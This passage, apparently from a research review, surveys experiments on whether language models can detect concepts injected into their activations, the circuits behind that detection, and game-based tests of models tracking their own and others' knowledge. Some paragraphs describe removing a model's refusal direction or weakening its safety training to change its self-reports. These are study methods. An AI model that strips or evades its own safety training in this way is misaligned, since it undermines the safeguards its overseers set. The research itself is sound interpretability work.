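Qwen named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. The models tended to choose common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partly recognized the concept, we would expect near misses, such as "lake" for "ocean".

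Three further experiments support the same conclusion. In the first, the researchers put the concept word into the conversation beforehand, as if the model had said it for no reason. In Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 18 points but detection by at most 11, and it caused no false positives. In the second, they stopped the injection before Qwen began to reply. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less when the injection was in the later layers. In the third, they counted how many words into Qwen's reply each guess came. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words and correct ones after 15 to 43, depending on the layer. We would expect this if the injection needed time to overcome the model's tendency to say "apple".

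Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' test with a list of nine concepts seems to contradict this, since Qwen-32B did better than chance after the injection had ended. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that the injection's effects persisted, not that the model recognized them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point. If traces of "death" remain in the stored activations, the word "death" may simply stand out in a list. They also found that prompts that improved detection in Qwen-32B tended to improve naming, which suggests a shared ability, but the link was not significant in two larger models.

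Detection depends partly on the concept. Opus 4.1 did better with abstract nouns, and the models Zou and colleagues tested located some concepts more accurately than others. There is good evidence that a model can detect an injection without identifying the concept, but weaker evidence that it never has any access to the content.

Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people may sense that something has affected them and then invent an explanation.

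### Injected concepts and suggestive prompts

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel question what the models are detecting. They argue that a test of introspection must require privileged access, meaning that the answer is not available from the input. It must also require second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations, for example that one of them has changed.

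Some related experiments fail the first condition. Besides the labelled sentences that Llama could sort from their wording, Singh and colleagues examined a study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues of conflicts between what a model knows and what its prompt says, such as a prompt claiming that the capital of France is Rome. That team measured from the activations how strongly the model held each belief, sorted the results into three groups, and had the model learn from examples to predict the group. Llama 3 70B predicted the correct group 46% of the time. A simple classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them, scored 50%.

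Concept injection meets the first condition, as Singh and colleagues agree, because the text is the same with and without an injection. They object that injected states were always unusual in Lindsey's trials, so a model that detected anything unusual would have done equally well. To separate detecting an injection from detecting an unusual state, they added trials with no injection, in which a prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and related everything to it.

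Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false positives and a fair number of detections, but they often reported an injected thought when there was only a suggestive prompt. When Singh and colleagues added a separate answer for manipulation through the prompt, Llama did little better than chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed this test. These results are consistent with Qwen-32B's success when the injection was falsely described, since the model could tell that something had happened but not what.

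Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an unusual state counts as introspection, because a model that reports a change when the text is ordinary has detected something internal. They seem right about access. Someone who feels dizzy may not know whether an ear infection or a fairground ride caused it, but she still has a way of knowing she is dizzy that other people lack. Singh and colleagues' experiment refutes only the more specific claim that these models recognize an injection as an injection.

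Their second condition, that the model represent its own processing, is harder to meet. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some threshold could be very reliable without representing the model's own processing, just as a thermostat responds to temperature without representing the idea of it. Every layer of a model uses activations, so using them can't be enough. Singh and colleagues say that even a model that passed their extended test would not have met this condition. They would find the evidence stronger if the internal signal responded to many kinds of disturbance, if the model also used it for other purposes, such as hedging its answers, and if it could be separated from simple cues such as size. Testing for these properties requires evidence from inside the model, of the kind *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) began to collect.

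Singh and colleagues require more than privileged access. A model that reports an injection before the concept appears in the text has such access, even if the mechanism is as crude as a threshold. Lindsey's fourth criterion is closer to their second condition, and neither he nor they claim that any of these experiments has established it.

### Stricter controls and smaller models

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, combined several controls in one study of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights. He altered a model's activations while it worked on ordinary test questions and asked it whether its computation had changed. He included trials with no alteration to detect models that always say yes. He also made random alterations, intended to disrupt the output as much as the real ones did, to check whether models notice only general damage. He gave the visible text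 to an unaltered copy of the model to measure how much an outsider could infer from it. In two of the models, he also varied the strength of the alteration.

None of the models reported alterations more accurately than chance. In the largest set of trials (more than 11,000 pairs), the probability of ranking an altered run above an unaltered one was 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5. Some models always answered no, and Mistral 7B nearly always answered yes. In seven of the eight models, random alterations produced more reports of a change than the real ones did.

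The information was nevertheless present in the activations. A simple classifier detected the alterations from one layer with 96% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75% in Mistral, and made no errors when it read later layers. After fine-tuning, Qwen reported all 100 alterations and gave no false alarms in 100 unaltered trials. Without this training, it always said that nothing had changed, but its average stated confidence in that answer was lower after an alteration (0.62) than otherwise (0.86).

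This is strong evidence about these models and alterations, but it doesn't overturn the earlier results. The models were much smaller than Opus 4.1 or the ones Lederman and Mahowald used. Ferrara mostly blanked out, scaled or replaced activations, which need not suggest any concept. He also made his alterations no earlier than the eighth layer, whereas Hahami and colleagues' Llama could locate only injections made in its first few layers. The damage-matched control worked as intended in only one model. In Mistral the random alterations were about 40% too disruptive, and in the other six models he matched their size but not how disruptive they were.

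In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3 32B which of nine sentences they had altered. It was right 90% of the time when they made the change in its first layer and 38% when they made it six layers later. They also found that a classifier could identify the altered sentence from the activations of a network with random weights 37% of the time, against 11% for guessing, so the architecture carries this information forward even before training. After a small part of the model's training, the classifier was right 98% of the time, while the model itself could still only guess. A model that reports the altered sentence has learned to use a signal that was easy to find, so even 90% accuracy does not show that it has any broader access to its own computation.

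### Access to something useful

Together, the experiments give good evidence that some models can detect a disturbance in their own activations, and sometimes locate it, when the text gives no sign of it. This privileged access is narrow, but unlike self-simulation, it is knowledge of a current state, which stricter definitions of introspection require. The ability is unreliable, and it may not extend to states that arise in normal use, because researchers produced the tested states artificially.

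But an inner eye would need to see states that explain behavior, and a model that knows only that its activations are unusual has little idea what it will do next. Tests of more useful states have had discouraging results. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), injecting a pattern representing pain changed what models did. The models could learn to name the state without error, but before this training they reported it at most 2.2 percentage points more often than in matched controls. In *Don't Ask* (2026), models gave numerical ratings of their own emotional states. Injections moved the ratings in the expected direction, but a rating often matched the activations for some other emotion better than those for the emotion being rated.

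None of these experiments measures how well a model predicts another agent. Lederman and Mahowald's question about whether another model had received an injection comes closest, but it was only a control, and the right answer was always no. Qwen often answered "yes", which could mean that it attributed its own disturbed state to the other model, but could equally reflect the same bias toward "yes" that made it report having hands.

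## The circuits behind detection and what they represent

Some models can tell from their activations that a researcher has injected a concept, but their replies don't show how they do it. Two teams have searched open models for the parts that produce these replies. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. For a model to report a disturbance to an earlier token, attention heads have to carry the information forward.

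### A default answer of "no"

In March 2026, Uzay Macar and colleagues published *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a study mainly of Google's Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 500 concepts, injecting each in layer 37 at strength 4. Gemma detected about 38% of the injections and gave no false alarms.

One experiment tested where detection happens by resetting the MLP's output to its average without an injection, one layer at a time. This had the largest effect in layer 45, where it cut detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. Resetting all the attention heads in a layer in the same way made little difference.

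They then broke the MLPs' computation down into features and ranked these by how strongly they pushed the model towards "No" rather than "Yes". They called the top 200 features "gates". The gates are typically most active without an injection, and become less active as an injection gets stronger. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal levels during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' levels from an injected run into a run without an injection, Gemma reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The 200 features that pushed most strongly towards "Yes" had no measurable effect in either test. So Gemma answers "No" by default, and an injection leads it to answer "Yes" mainly by suppressing the features that push towards "No".

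The features that weaken the gates, which Macar and colleagues call evidence carriers, sit mostly in the layers just after the injection and become more active as the injection gets stronger. Some are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others respond to many concepts and normally accompany exclamations or changes of subject in informal writing. Different concepts activate different carriers, but these act on the same gates. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and each has very little effect. Resetting 441,000 of them cut detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. Resetting the carriers that feed the most important gate roughly doubled that gate's activity.

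Detection can't be explained solely by some concept vectors happening to point in a direction that makes the model say yes. The researchers took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between their vectors, then the opposite difference. If detection depended on a single direction, at most one of the two could be detected, but both were for 23.3% of 1,000 pairs. One direction still matters a good deal. When the researchers changed easily detected concepts along it to resemble concepts that Gemma misses, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. Changing everything except that direction reduced detection nearly as much, to 44.4%.

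Naming the concept depends largely on other components, which are in later layers. When the researchers made Gemma begin its reply by saying it had detected a thought, it named the concept correctly 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% of the time after they also reset the gates. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's view that a model can notice an injection without knowing which concept was injected.

### How training produces and hides the ability

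The ability to detect injected thoughts appears with post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injected thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one. The gates also responded much more weakly to injections than they did after post-training.

Macar and colleagues narrowed this down with OLMo 3.1 32B, because its developers have published versions from successive stages of training. After OLMo had learned to imitate example replies, it was 11.5 percentage points less likely to report an injection when there was one than when there wasn't. The next stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favor the better of two replies. After DPO, OLMo was 9.8 points more likely to report an injection when there was one than when there wasn't.

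The researchers then trained the earlier version themselves on 5,000 such pairs, which produced a gap of 14.4 points in the right direction. Training it only to imitate the better replies left a gap of 13.5 points in the wrong direction, and randomly swapping the better and worse replies left almost no gap. The subject of the pairs mattered much less, as pairs about math alone still produced a gap of 7.8 points.

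It is unclear why learning to tell better replies from worse ones has this effect. That learning also isn't the whole explanation, since DPO on the original Gemma gave a gap of at most 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's released assistant. But the math result doesn't fit easily with a close analogy to Humphrey's account, because learning to prefer good math answers doesn't obviously reward predicting others.

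Post-training also seems to teach models to deny having thoughts, which hides some of what they can detect. Macar and colleagues removed the refusal direction, which is the difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests, from Gemma's layers. With injections at strength 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and detection with correct naming rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The gates responded to injections as before, so they are not simply part of the refusal mechanism.

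The researchers got an even larger improvement by adding a single trained vector to the MLP's output in layer 29 on every trial. They trained the vector on 400 concepts to produce correct reports. On 100 new concepts, injected at strength 4, it raised detection by 74.7 points and detection with correct naming by 54.7, with no false alarms. A single added vector can't do much computation, so Gemma must already have had most of what it needed to detect and name the concepts.

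### Gate heads and router heads

In September 2026, Zou and colleagues traced the attention heads that models use in the researchers' test with ten labelled words, where the model has to pick the altered word or answer "none". Besides Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, they tested Qwen3-4B, which located 54% of injections and correctly answered "none" in 89% of trials without an injection.

They first looked for heads that affect whether the model reports any position at all. In each model, they used an optimization procedure to choose 32 heads from the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of the model's total, which they call gate heads. They tested the gate heads by swapping their outputs between runs with and without an injection.

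| Model | "None" answers after an injection | The same, with gate heads reset | Positions reported without an injection | The same, with gate heads set as after an injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.7% | 81.5% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 60.7% | 37.2% | 69.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 80.7% | 12.2% | 62.6% |

Randomly chosen sets of 32 heads from the same layers had smaller effects.

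One or two heads in a later layer, which Zou and colleagues call router heads, mainly determine which position the model reports. After an injection, these heads attend more to the token that follows the altered word. When the researchers redirected this attention to a different word, Qwen named that word 63% of the time, Llama 70% and Gemma 36%. Gemma still named the altered word 28% of the time, but the other two rarely did.

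The researchers also combined the two interventions, taking the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word, such as word 3, and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another, say word 7. The models named the location from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of these trials and the one from the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run without an injection, the models answered "none" 54% to 76% of the time, even though the router heads' outputs still carried a location.

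The gate heads also help explain why models locate some concepts better than others. The concepts that models located better changed the heads' inputs slightly more than the others did, by a factor of 1.04 to 1.22 depending on the model and the measure. The larger difference was in how well those changes aligned with what the heads respond to, which was better by a factor of 1.13 to 3.85. A large disturbance may therefore go unreported if it aligns poorly with what the heads respond to.

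The same division of labor appears in all three model families, with the router heads about half to two thirds of the way through each model. But all three models are small, and the researchers had to search for the heads separately in each one. The models also don't depend on the heads equally. Removing the main part of the gate heads' response to an injection cut correct answers from 48% to 5% in Qwen and from 84% to 14% in Gemma, but only from 69% to 57% in Llama.

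### Two accounts of one ability

Both teams found that the components controlling whether a model reports an injection are largely separate from those that supply the details (the concept's name or its position). In both accounts, the model can contain these details and still answer that nothing happened.

Macar and colleagues found most of the effect in MLPs and none in any single attention head, whereas Zou and colleagues could control reports through attention heads. The tasks probably explain much of this difference. In Zou and colleagues' task, the injection affects one word in the middle of the prompt, and only attention can carry its effects to the end. In Macar and colleagues' task, the injection continues while the model answers, so the MLPs can respond to it directly. Zou and colleagues' gate heads also act as a group of 32 spread over several layers, so tests of one head or one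 layer at a time could miss their effect.

The two teams use the word "gate" for different things. Macar and colleagues' gates are features that push the answer towards "no", and an injection weakens them. Zou and colleagues' gate heads carry a signal that can push the answer either way. The heads might work by weakening features of the first kind, but neither team tested this.

Macar and colleagues call the mechanism anomaly detection, but Zou and colleagues argue against a generic anomaly detector because random vectors of the same size had no such effect. However, a random vector mostly changes activations in ways that have little meaning for the model, so an anomaly detector that responds only to meaningful activity might also miss it.

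### Injected and natural states

Neither study shows that the circuit responds to states that arise in ordinary use. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, tested a related question by training small models to report the activity of a single MLP neuron. After ordinary training, the models' reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers replaced a neuron's value, the reports often didn't match the new value, especially for neurons in later layers, because the models had learned to guess the value from the text.

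Including replaced values in the training largely fixed this. Tang and colleagues then disabled attention heads one at a time to find which ones the models used to report natural values and which they used to report replaced values. The two sets overlapped more than expected by chance, but more heads contributed to reporting natural values. Heads that attended to the neuron's token only when the neuron's value was unusually large were more common among those used for replaced values. Tang and colleagues suggest that the circuit for natural states may include the one for anomalies along with other components. If so, concept injection reveals only part of what a model needs to observe itself. But training created these circuits, so the result doesn't show that models without this training have the other components.

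### A disturbance or an agent

In Zou and colleagues' models, one group of attention heads affects whether the model reports a change, and another affects the location it reports. The circuit resembles a burglar alarm in which one part determines whether it sounds and another shows which window is open. Such an alarm gives accurate information about the house but represents nothing about the people who live there.

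Zou and colleagues go further and take the result as indirect support for Lindsey's requirement that a model represent its own state before reporting it. When the gate heads are reset, supplying a location doesn't produce a report, so the report is not a direct translation of the disturbance into words. But the burglar alarm would also pass this test, because it shows no window number when switched off. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues are more cautious about their similar results. They suggest the name "intervention reporting" and do not claim that the model monitors its own thinking.

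Humphrey's argument depends on having a self-model that connects one's beliefs and desires to one's actions. A language model that only detects disturbances has no such self-model to apply to others. Learning that another model's activations are unusual would not let it predict what that model will do next.

Details of Gemma's circuit also suggest something less than a self-model. The most important gate is active in ordinary text just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no", so it seems to be a general part of giving negative answers. When Macar and colleagues had Gemma answer as the "user" in the conversation instead of the assistant, it still detected some injections and gave no false alarms. Detection worked best in the assistant's role, but it evidently doesn't require the model to answer as itself.

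More direct evidence comes from the added vector, which made Gemma worse at two other kinds of self-knowledge. If the vector had improved a general ability to observe oneself, these should have improved too. Gemma recognized 16.1% of the replies that someone else had written for it, down from 36.3%. It also admitted less often that a hint had changed its answer to an exam question, in 21.5% of cases instead of 37.5% on one set of questions. Part of the decline may be because the vector tends to make replies shorter and more assertive. Macar and colleagues point out that they trained the vector for a narrow purpose and that broader training might do better.

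Preferences are closer to what Humphrey had in mind, because they drive choices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that a single added vector can make a model both take risks and describe itself as risk-seeking. Lindsey thinks this self-knowledge may depend partly on mechanisms like those that detect injections, but nobody has traced a circuit that both use.

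In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for signs of privileged self-knowledge inside models they had trained to make choices. With enough of this training, the models began to report their preferences accurately, although the researchers never trained them to report anything. The researchers then estimated how much each part of a model contributed to its choices and to its reports. The two sets of contributions were more alike in models whose reports were accurate.

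*Can LLMs Introspect?* notes that the models in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment with condos and other choices might have been recalling a stored fact about their preferences instead of monitoring how they decide. Similar patterns for choosing and reporting make it less likely that the reports come from a completely separate stored fact. They don't show that the model can use what it knows about its own preferences to predict anyone else's choices.

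### The missing experiment

To find out whether a model uses the same components to understand itself and others, researchers would have to identify the components behind its self-reports, then disable those components while the model predicts what another agent will do. If the inner-eye hypothesis is right, the predictions should get less accurate, and by more than when researchers disable the same number of random components in the same layers. Accuracy should fall most for agents that resemble the model. The test would have to avoid yes-or-no questions, because disabling Gemma's gates would probably affect its answers to any such question.

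The closest work so far concerns only models' understanding of others. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines stories in which someone has an outdated belief. In one, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and then the owner moves it. Certain attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B respond to whether Alice's belief still matches the facts. Mostly the same heads respond to whether a photograph of the truck is out of date, and to whether a copied list in a computer program still holds an old value. Adding activation patterns taken from the photograph stories shifted the model towards Alice's outdated belief, and worked slightly better than adding patterns taken from stories about beliefs.

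This shows how an overlap could mislead. A false belief doesn't match the world, and an injected concept doesn't match the text around it, so heads that responded to both might simply detect mismatches, without a self-model. The experiment would therefore need a control task such as the photograph stories, and disabling the self-report components should impair predictions about agents more than answers about photographs.

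No published study appears to have run this experiment. Franke (2026) takes the same general approach in *On Emergent Social World Models*, asking whether models use shared mechanisms for theory of mind (the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others) and for working out what a speaker means. For introspection, the components that Atkinson and colleagues link to preferences would be a better place to start than the circuit for injected concepts, since preferences help predict what an agent will do.

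Some indirect evidence points against a shared mechanism for detecting injections and theory of mind. Removing the refusal direction made Gemma much better at reporting injections. If the same components supported theory of mind, we might expect a similar change to improve it too. But according to both *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) and *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), weakening models' safety training made them attribute more of a mind to themselves and left their theory of mind largely unchanged. This evidence is weak because removing refusal may only make a model more willing to report what it had already detected, and because a model can claim to have a mind without knowing anything about it.

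## Tracking another agent's beliefs without tracking one's own ignorance

A model that kept good track of what others know while losing track of what it knows itself would show that models don't have to understand themselves to understand others. Christopher Ackerman looked for this combination with a game, which he published in March 2026 and later revised. The model plays the game itself and scores points by acting on who knows what, whereas in most tests of theory of mind a model answers questions about characters in a story.

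### Ask, tell or pass

The model plays A, whose teammate is B, against C and D. Each turn describes a room with a few containers, such as a bag, a box and a basket. Players put objects into the containers, move them, and enter or leave the room. Anyone in the room knows everything that happens there, while anyone outside learns only who enters and leaves.

The players then learn which of them will be asked about the contents of which container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before the question, the model may take one action. It can ask or tell another player what a container holds, which loses its team half a point, or it can pass without losing points. Players may lie.

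In one scenario, everybody is in the room when C puts an apple in the box. You leave, and you learn that you will have to say what is in the box. The others stayed behind, and under the rules nobody would have told you if one of them had moved the apple. The intended action is therefore to ask B, who wants your team to win. If you had stayed, you would know the answer and should pass.

In another scenario, B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. You are told that B will be asked what is in the bag. You saw the swap, but B did not and will answer "apple", so you should spend half a point to tell B about the ball. If nobody had touched the apple, B would answer correctly without help, and telling B would waste the half point.

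Ackerman wrote 26 scenarios that varied what each player knew, presented each one ten times to 28 models, and also had ten people play. He searched four public collections of training text for twelve distinctive phrases from the game and found few or no matches, so the models had probably not seen the game.

### What the models got right

People had no difficulty with the game. When models answered without a reasoning trace, the best tracked what others knew as well as people did, but none tracked its own knowledge that well. The table shows average scores for seven of the more capable models, again without a trace. For the last column, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed.

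| What the model has to judge | Score from the story | Score from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it knows the answer itself | 53.2% | 91.9% |
| Whether its teammate knows the answer | 89.3% | 98.1% |
| Whether an absent teammate's belief is true or false | 64.3% | 97.4% |
| Whether it should help the player, who may be an opponent | 60.9% | 76.6% |
| When to deceive an opponent | 14.8% | 28.6% |

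GPT-5.2 had the most lopsided results, scoring 98.3% on both judgments about what its teammate knew or believed but 50% on its own knowledge. Four of the other six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, also scored 50% on their own knowledge, presumably because they passed every time, whether or not they knew the answer. The scores from the list show that most of these models could choose the right action once told who knew what.

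Self-knowledge scores did not correlate with scores on any other task, or with a model's general ability or release date. Ackerman takes this as a sign that self-knowledge is a separate problem. But the missing correlation is weak evidence for that, because when most of the better models have the same score, there is little variation to correlate with anything.

The game's payoffs also make the right action in the first scenario somewhat unclear. Asking B guarantees a net gain of half a point, assuming B is truthful. Passing gains a full point if the apple is still in the box, so it is the better choice for a player who thinks that is more than 50% likely. In one reasoning trace, DeepSeek-R1 worked through these payoffs and then passed. A model might therefore pass even though it has noticed that it can't be sure where the apple is.

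Ackerman avoided this problem in a second check, which kept the stories but asked for a one-word answer instead of an action. Six models were right 95.0% of the time about whether their teammate knew for certain what a container held, and 99.7% of the time about what a mistaken teammate believed. They were right only 61.5% of the time about whether they themselves knew for certain. Seven weaker models did better on this last question (73.8%), although they did worse on the two about the teammate.

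With a reasoning trace, models did well at tracking others, and some reached human level at tracking themselves. In the traces, models often repeated the facts and went through what each player had seen, in effect writing out the list that Ackerman supplied in the other version. This success doesn't involve privileged access, since anyone can read the trace. Traces that called the model's own player "you" led to the wrong action more often than traces that used "I", though models that used "I" very heavily tended to keep stating that they knew the answer.

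Other work supports the finding that recent models can be good at modeling others. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play repeated games against computer opponents. One game was a disguised version of rock-paper-scissors, in which some opponents followed simple patterns and others anticipated the player's reasoning. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, adjusted how many steps ahead it thought to suit the opponent and outscored the human participants.

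### How a model looks up what Bob believes

A model that can't track its own knowledge needs some other way to work out what people believe. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes one, found mainly by studying Llama 3 70B. In the paper's stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is asked what one of them believes a container holds, and the correct answer is "unknown" if that person could not have seen it being filled.

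Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model finds the answer in four steps.

1. It gives each character, object and drink a tag that records its place in the order of the story. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second object, and coffee is the second drink.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the tags for Carla and the cup next to the tag for the second drink. This ties the three together.
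3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their tags to the last token of the prompt. Attention heads find the earlier token with matching tags and bring back the tag stored with them, "second drink".
4. It uses that tag to find the drink itself and brings back the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of the two searches a lookback. Each relies on two matching markers, like the halves of a cloakroom ticket. One stays with the stored information, and the model uses the other to find it later. A model processes a story before it receives any question about it, so it helps to place these markers along the way.

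To test this account, the researchers copied activations at the last token from a second story into the original. In the original story, the correct answer was "coffee", the second drink. The second story used different drinks and reversed the order of the characters, so its correct answer was "tea", the first drink. When they copied activations from after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because by then it had already retrieved the word. When they copied activations from between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which was correct in neither story. The account predicts this, because at that stage the model has only the tag "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

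If the story adds a sentence saying that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model uses a third lookback. It tags that sentence and, when it reaches the question, uses the tag to retrieve information about Carla. The model can then treat Bob as knowing about the coffee. The researchers think the model retrieves Carla's own tag, but their evidence for this is preliminary.

None of these steps refers to the model's own states. The model looks up who did what and who could see it. It does not imagine being Bob, as simulation theory proposes, or apply a lesson learned by looking inward, as Humphrey's natural psychologist does. But the task makes this easy, because the prompt states that characters form beliefs only about what they do or observe. The researchers also analyzed only stories that the model answered correctly. The experiments show that a model can track beliefs this way, but not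 how it understands people in less tidy situations.

Later studies suggest that much of this machinery is not specific to beliefs either. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." The part of the activations that held a color did not mark it as a belief, and changing it affected answers about reality as strongly as answers about Anna's belief. A separate part, active when the model reached the question, determined whether the model used Anna's belief or the real color. The companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), extends this account to statements about other times, about pictures and about things that might have happened.

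Sahin and colleagues found that largely the same attention heads respond to outdated beliefs, photographs and copied lists. They suggest that these heads signal when a record no longer matches the world, and that this signal determines whether a lookback retrieves the old value or the current one. They acknowledge that models may also have circuits specific to beliefs that their tests did not find.

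Language models can fail to keep one character's knowledge separate from another's. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested OLMo 2 13B on stories in which one character moves an object and another may or may not see it. The character who moved the object always knows where it is, but when the question was about that character, the model's answer depended partly on what the other character had seen.

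### An uneven comparison

The lookback account also suggests that a model might fail Ackerman's first scenario for reasons that have little to do with the self. When B has a false belief about the bag, the story describes the change that B missed. Both the apple and the ball are in the text, and the model only has to notice that B saw just one of them. When the model's own player leaves the room, the story stops describing what happens to the containers. The text mentions only the apple, so a lookup returns "apple" and nothing in the text conflicts with it. To realize that it doesn't know what is in the bag, the model has to consider events that the story doesn't describe.

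In the scenarios that test whether a teammate knows the answer, the model never has to do this, because B either is in the room or has missed a change that the story describes. A fairer comparison would have both A and B leave while C and D stay, then ask whether B knows what is in the box. If models said yes, they would be making the same mistake about B that they make about themselves.

Some of Ackerman's results fit this explanation. In the version with a list, the line about the model's own belief comes with a reminder that things can happen while the model is out of the room. With that reminder, six of the seven models scored 100%. In one trace that ended in the wrong action, DeepSeek-R1 quoted the rule that a player outside the room doesn't hear about changes, then concluded that nothing had changed because the story didn't mention any changes.

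*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite pattern in a different game. Two copies of a model have to choose the same word from a list without communicating. In one example, one player is a tailor, the other is a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". If each knows who the other is, the best choice is "stitches", which suits them both. In a harder version, the tailor knows the partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor. The surgeon has no reason to think of fabric or stitches, so both should choose "scalpel".

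In the harder version, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always made the expected choice, but most of the other 13 models did so in only about 20% to 30% of games. When they failed, their reasoning most often contained mistakes about what the partner knew, and seldom about what they knew themselves. The study used only ten scenarios, and the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to classify the mistakes.

In Rocca and colleagues' game, the prompt tells each player what it doesn't know, while in Ackerman's the player has to infer this. Ackerman's models also did well once they had the information in a list. Both results would make sense if models have trouble with whichever player's knowledge is harder to infer, and no special trouble with their own.

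Models can also struggle with first-person wording. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) reports that models of the time handled false beliefs correctly in 80.7% of cases when a third person held them, but in only 54.4% when the prompt said "I believe". The "I" was the person writing the prompt, so the gap does not reflect the models' knowledge of themselves. The models may have been more inclined to correct a user than to acknowledge what the user believed.

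Ackerman compares the models' failure to that of young children. Rohwer and colleagues found that children recognize this kind of ignorance in themselves only after the age of five, but *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments* found that three-year-olds can judge their own knowledge if asked in a suitable way. A child who wrongly claims to know what is in a box may therefore have misunderstood the question, and a model may have done the same.

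### Necessary or merely helpful

A single system that models others well without modeling itself would refute the claim that modeling others requires modeling oneself. GPT-5.2 comes close, at least for knowledge and belief, and lookbacks show how such a system could be possible. The uneven comparison may partly explain GPT-5.2's poor score on its own knowledge, but the model still tracked its teammate's knowledge almost perfectly and showed no sign of tracking its own.

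But Humphrey claimed only that self-knowledge helps, and Ackerman's game can't test that. A model that tracks another agent's beliefs without tracking its own ignorance shows that this kind of self-knowledge isn't necessary. To find out whether it helps, we would have to compare the same model with more and less self-knowledge.

*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on how models monitor their own thinking, suggests that improving this ability might help them reason about other agents and users. It cites work by Leer and colleagues in which prompts meant to encourage this monitoring improved models' theory of mind. This result only weakly supports the inner-eye hypothesis, because the prompts may have helped simply by making the models reason more carefully.

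The results are also awkward for Carruthers's view that we know our own minds by applying our mindreading to ourselves. On this view, a model that can work out from the story what B knows should also be able to work out what player A knows. But if the self-knowledge scenarios are harder because they involve undescribed events, failing them is not evidence against the view.

In people, the two abilities seem more closely connected. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams, Carruthers and colleagues, 2020) found that autistic children and adolescents, who tend to find mindreading harder, were also less accurate than others on an explicit test of self-monitoring. Adults without autism became less accurate on the same test when they had to do a mindreading task at the same time. The review *The future of metacognition research* reports that a similarly demanding task without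 mindreading had no such effect, and that children begin to pass tests of both abilities at around four or five.

The human evidence is mixed. In *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is* (Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson, 2019), people bet on whether their own answers were right. Autistic adults judged their answers as accurately as a matched group but took longer. Even if the two abilities share resources in people, models need not be built the same way. They learned about other minds from an enormous amount of text, and a few lookups may be enough to follow a simple story.

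The most serious limit on Ackerman's result is that the "self" the model has to track in the game is player A, a character the prompt calls "you". Any other reader could work out from the text what A knows and doesn't know, so the game doesn't test privileged access. A model could fail it and still be able to simulate its own answers or detect a concept injected into its activations. It could even use such abilities to predict others, and nobody could tell from its scores in this game.

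Ackerman (2026) studies the other kind of self-knowledge separately in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*. He uses methods inspired by animal research to test whether models can monitor and control their own internal states, without taking their self-descriptions at face value, and finds that they can, to a limited degree. Since the two studies measure different things, a model's failure in the game doesn't show that it lacks metacognition in this sense.

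The human comparison is also rough because it uses only ten selected people. That is enough to show that the game is playable, but not to measure human performance precisely.

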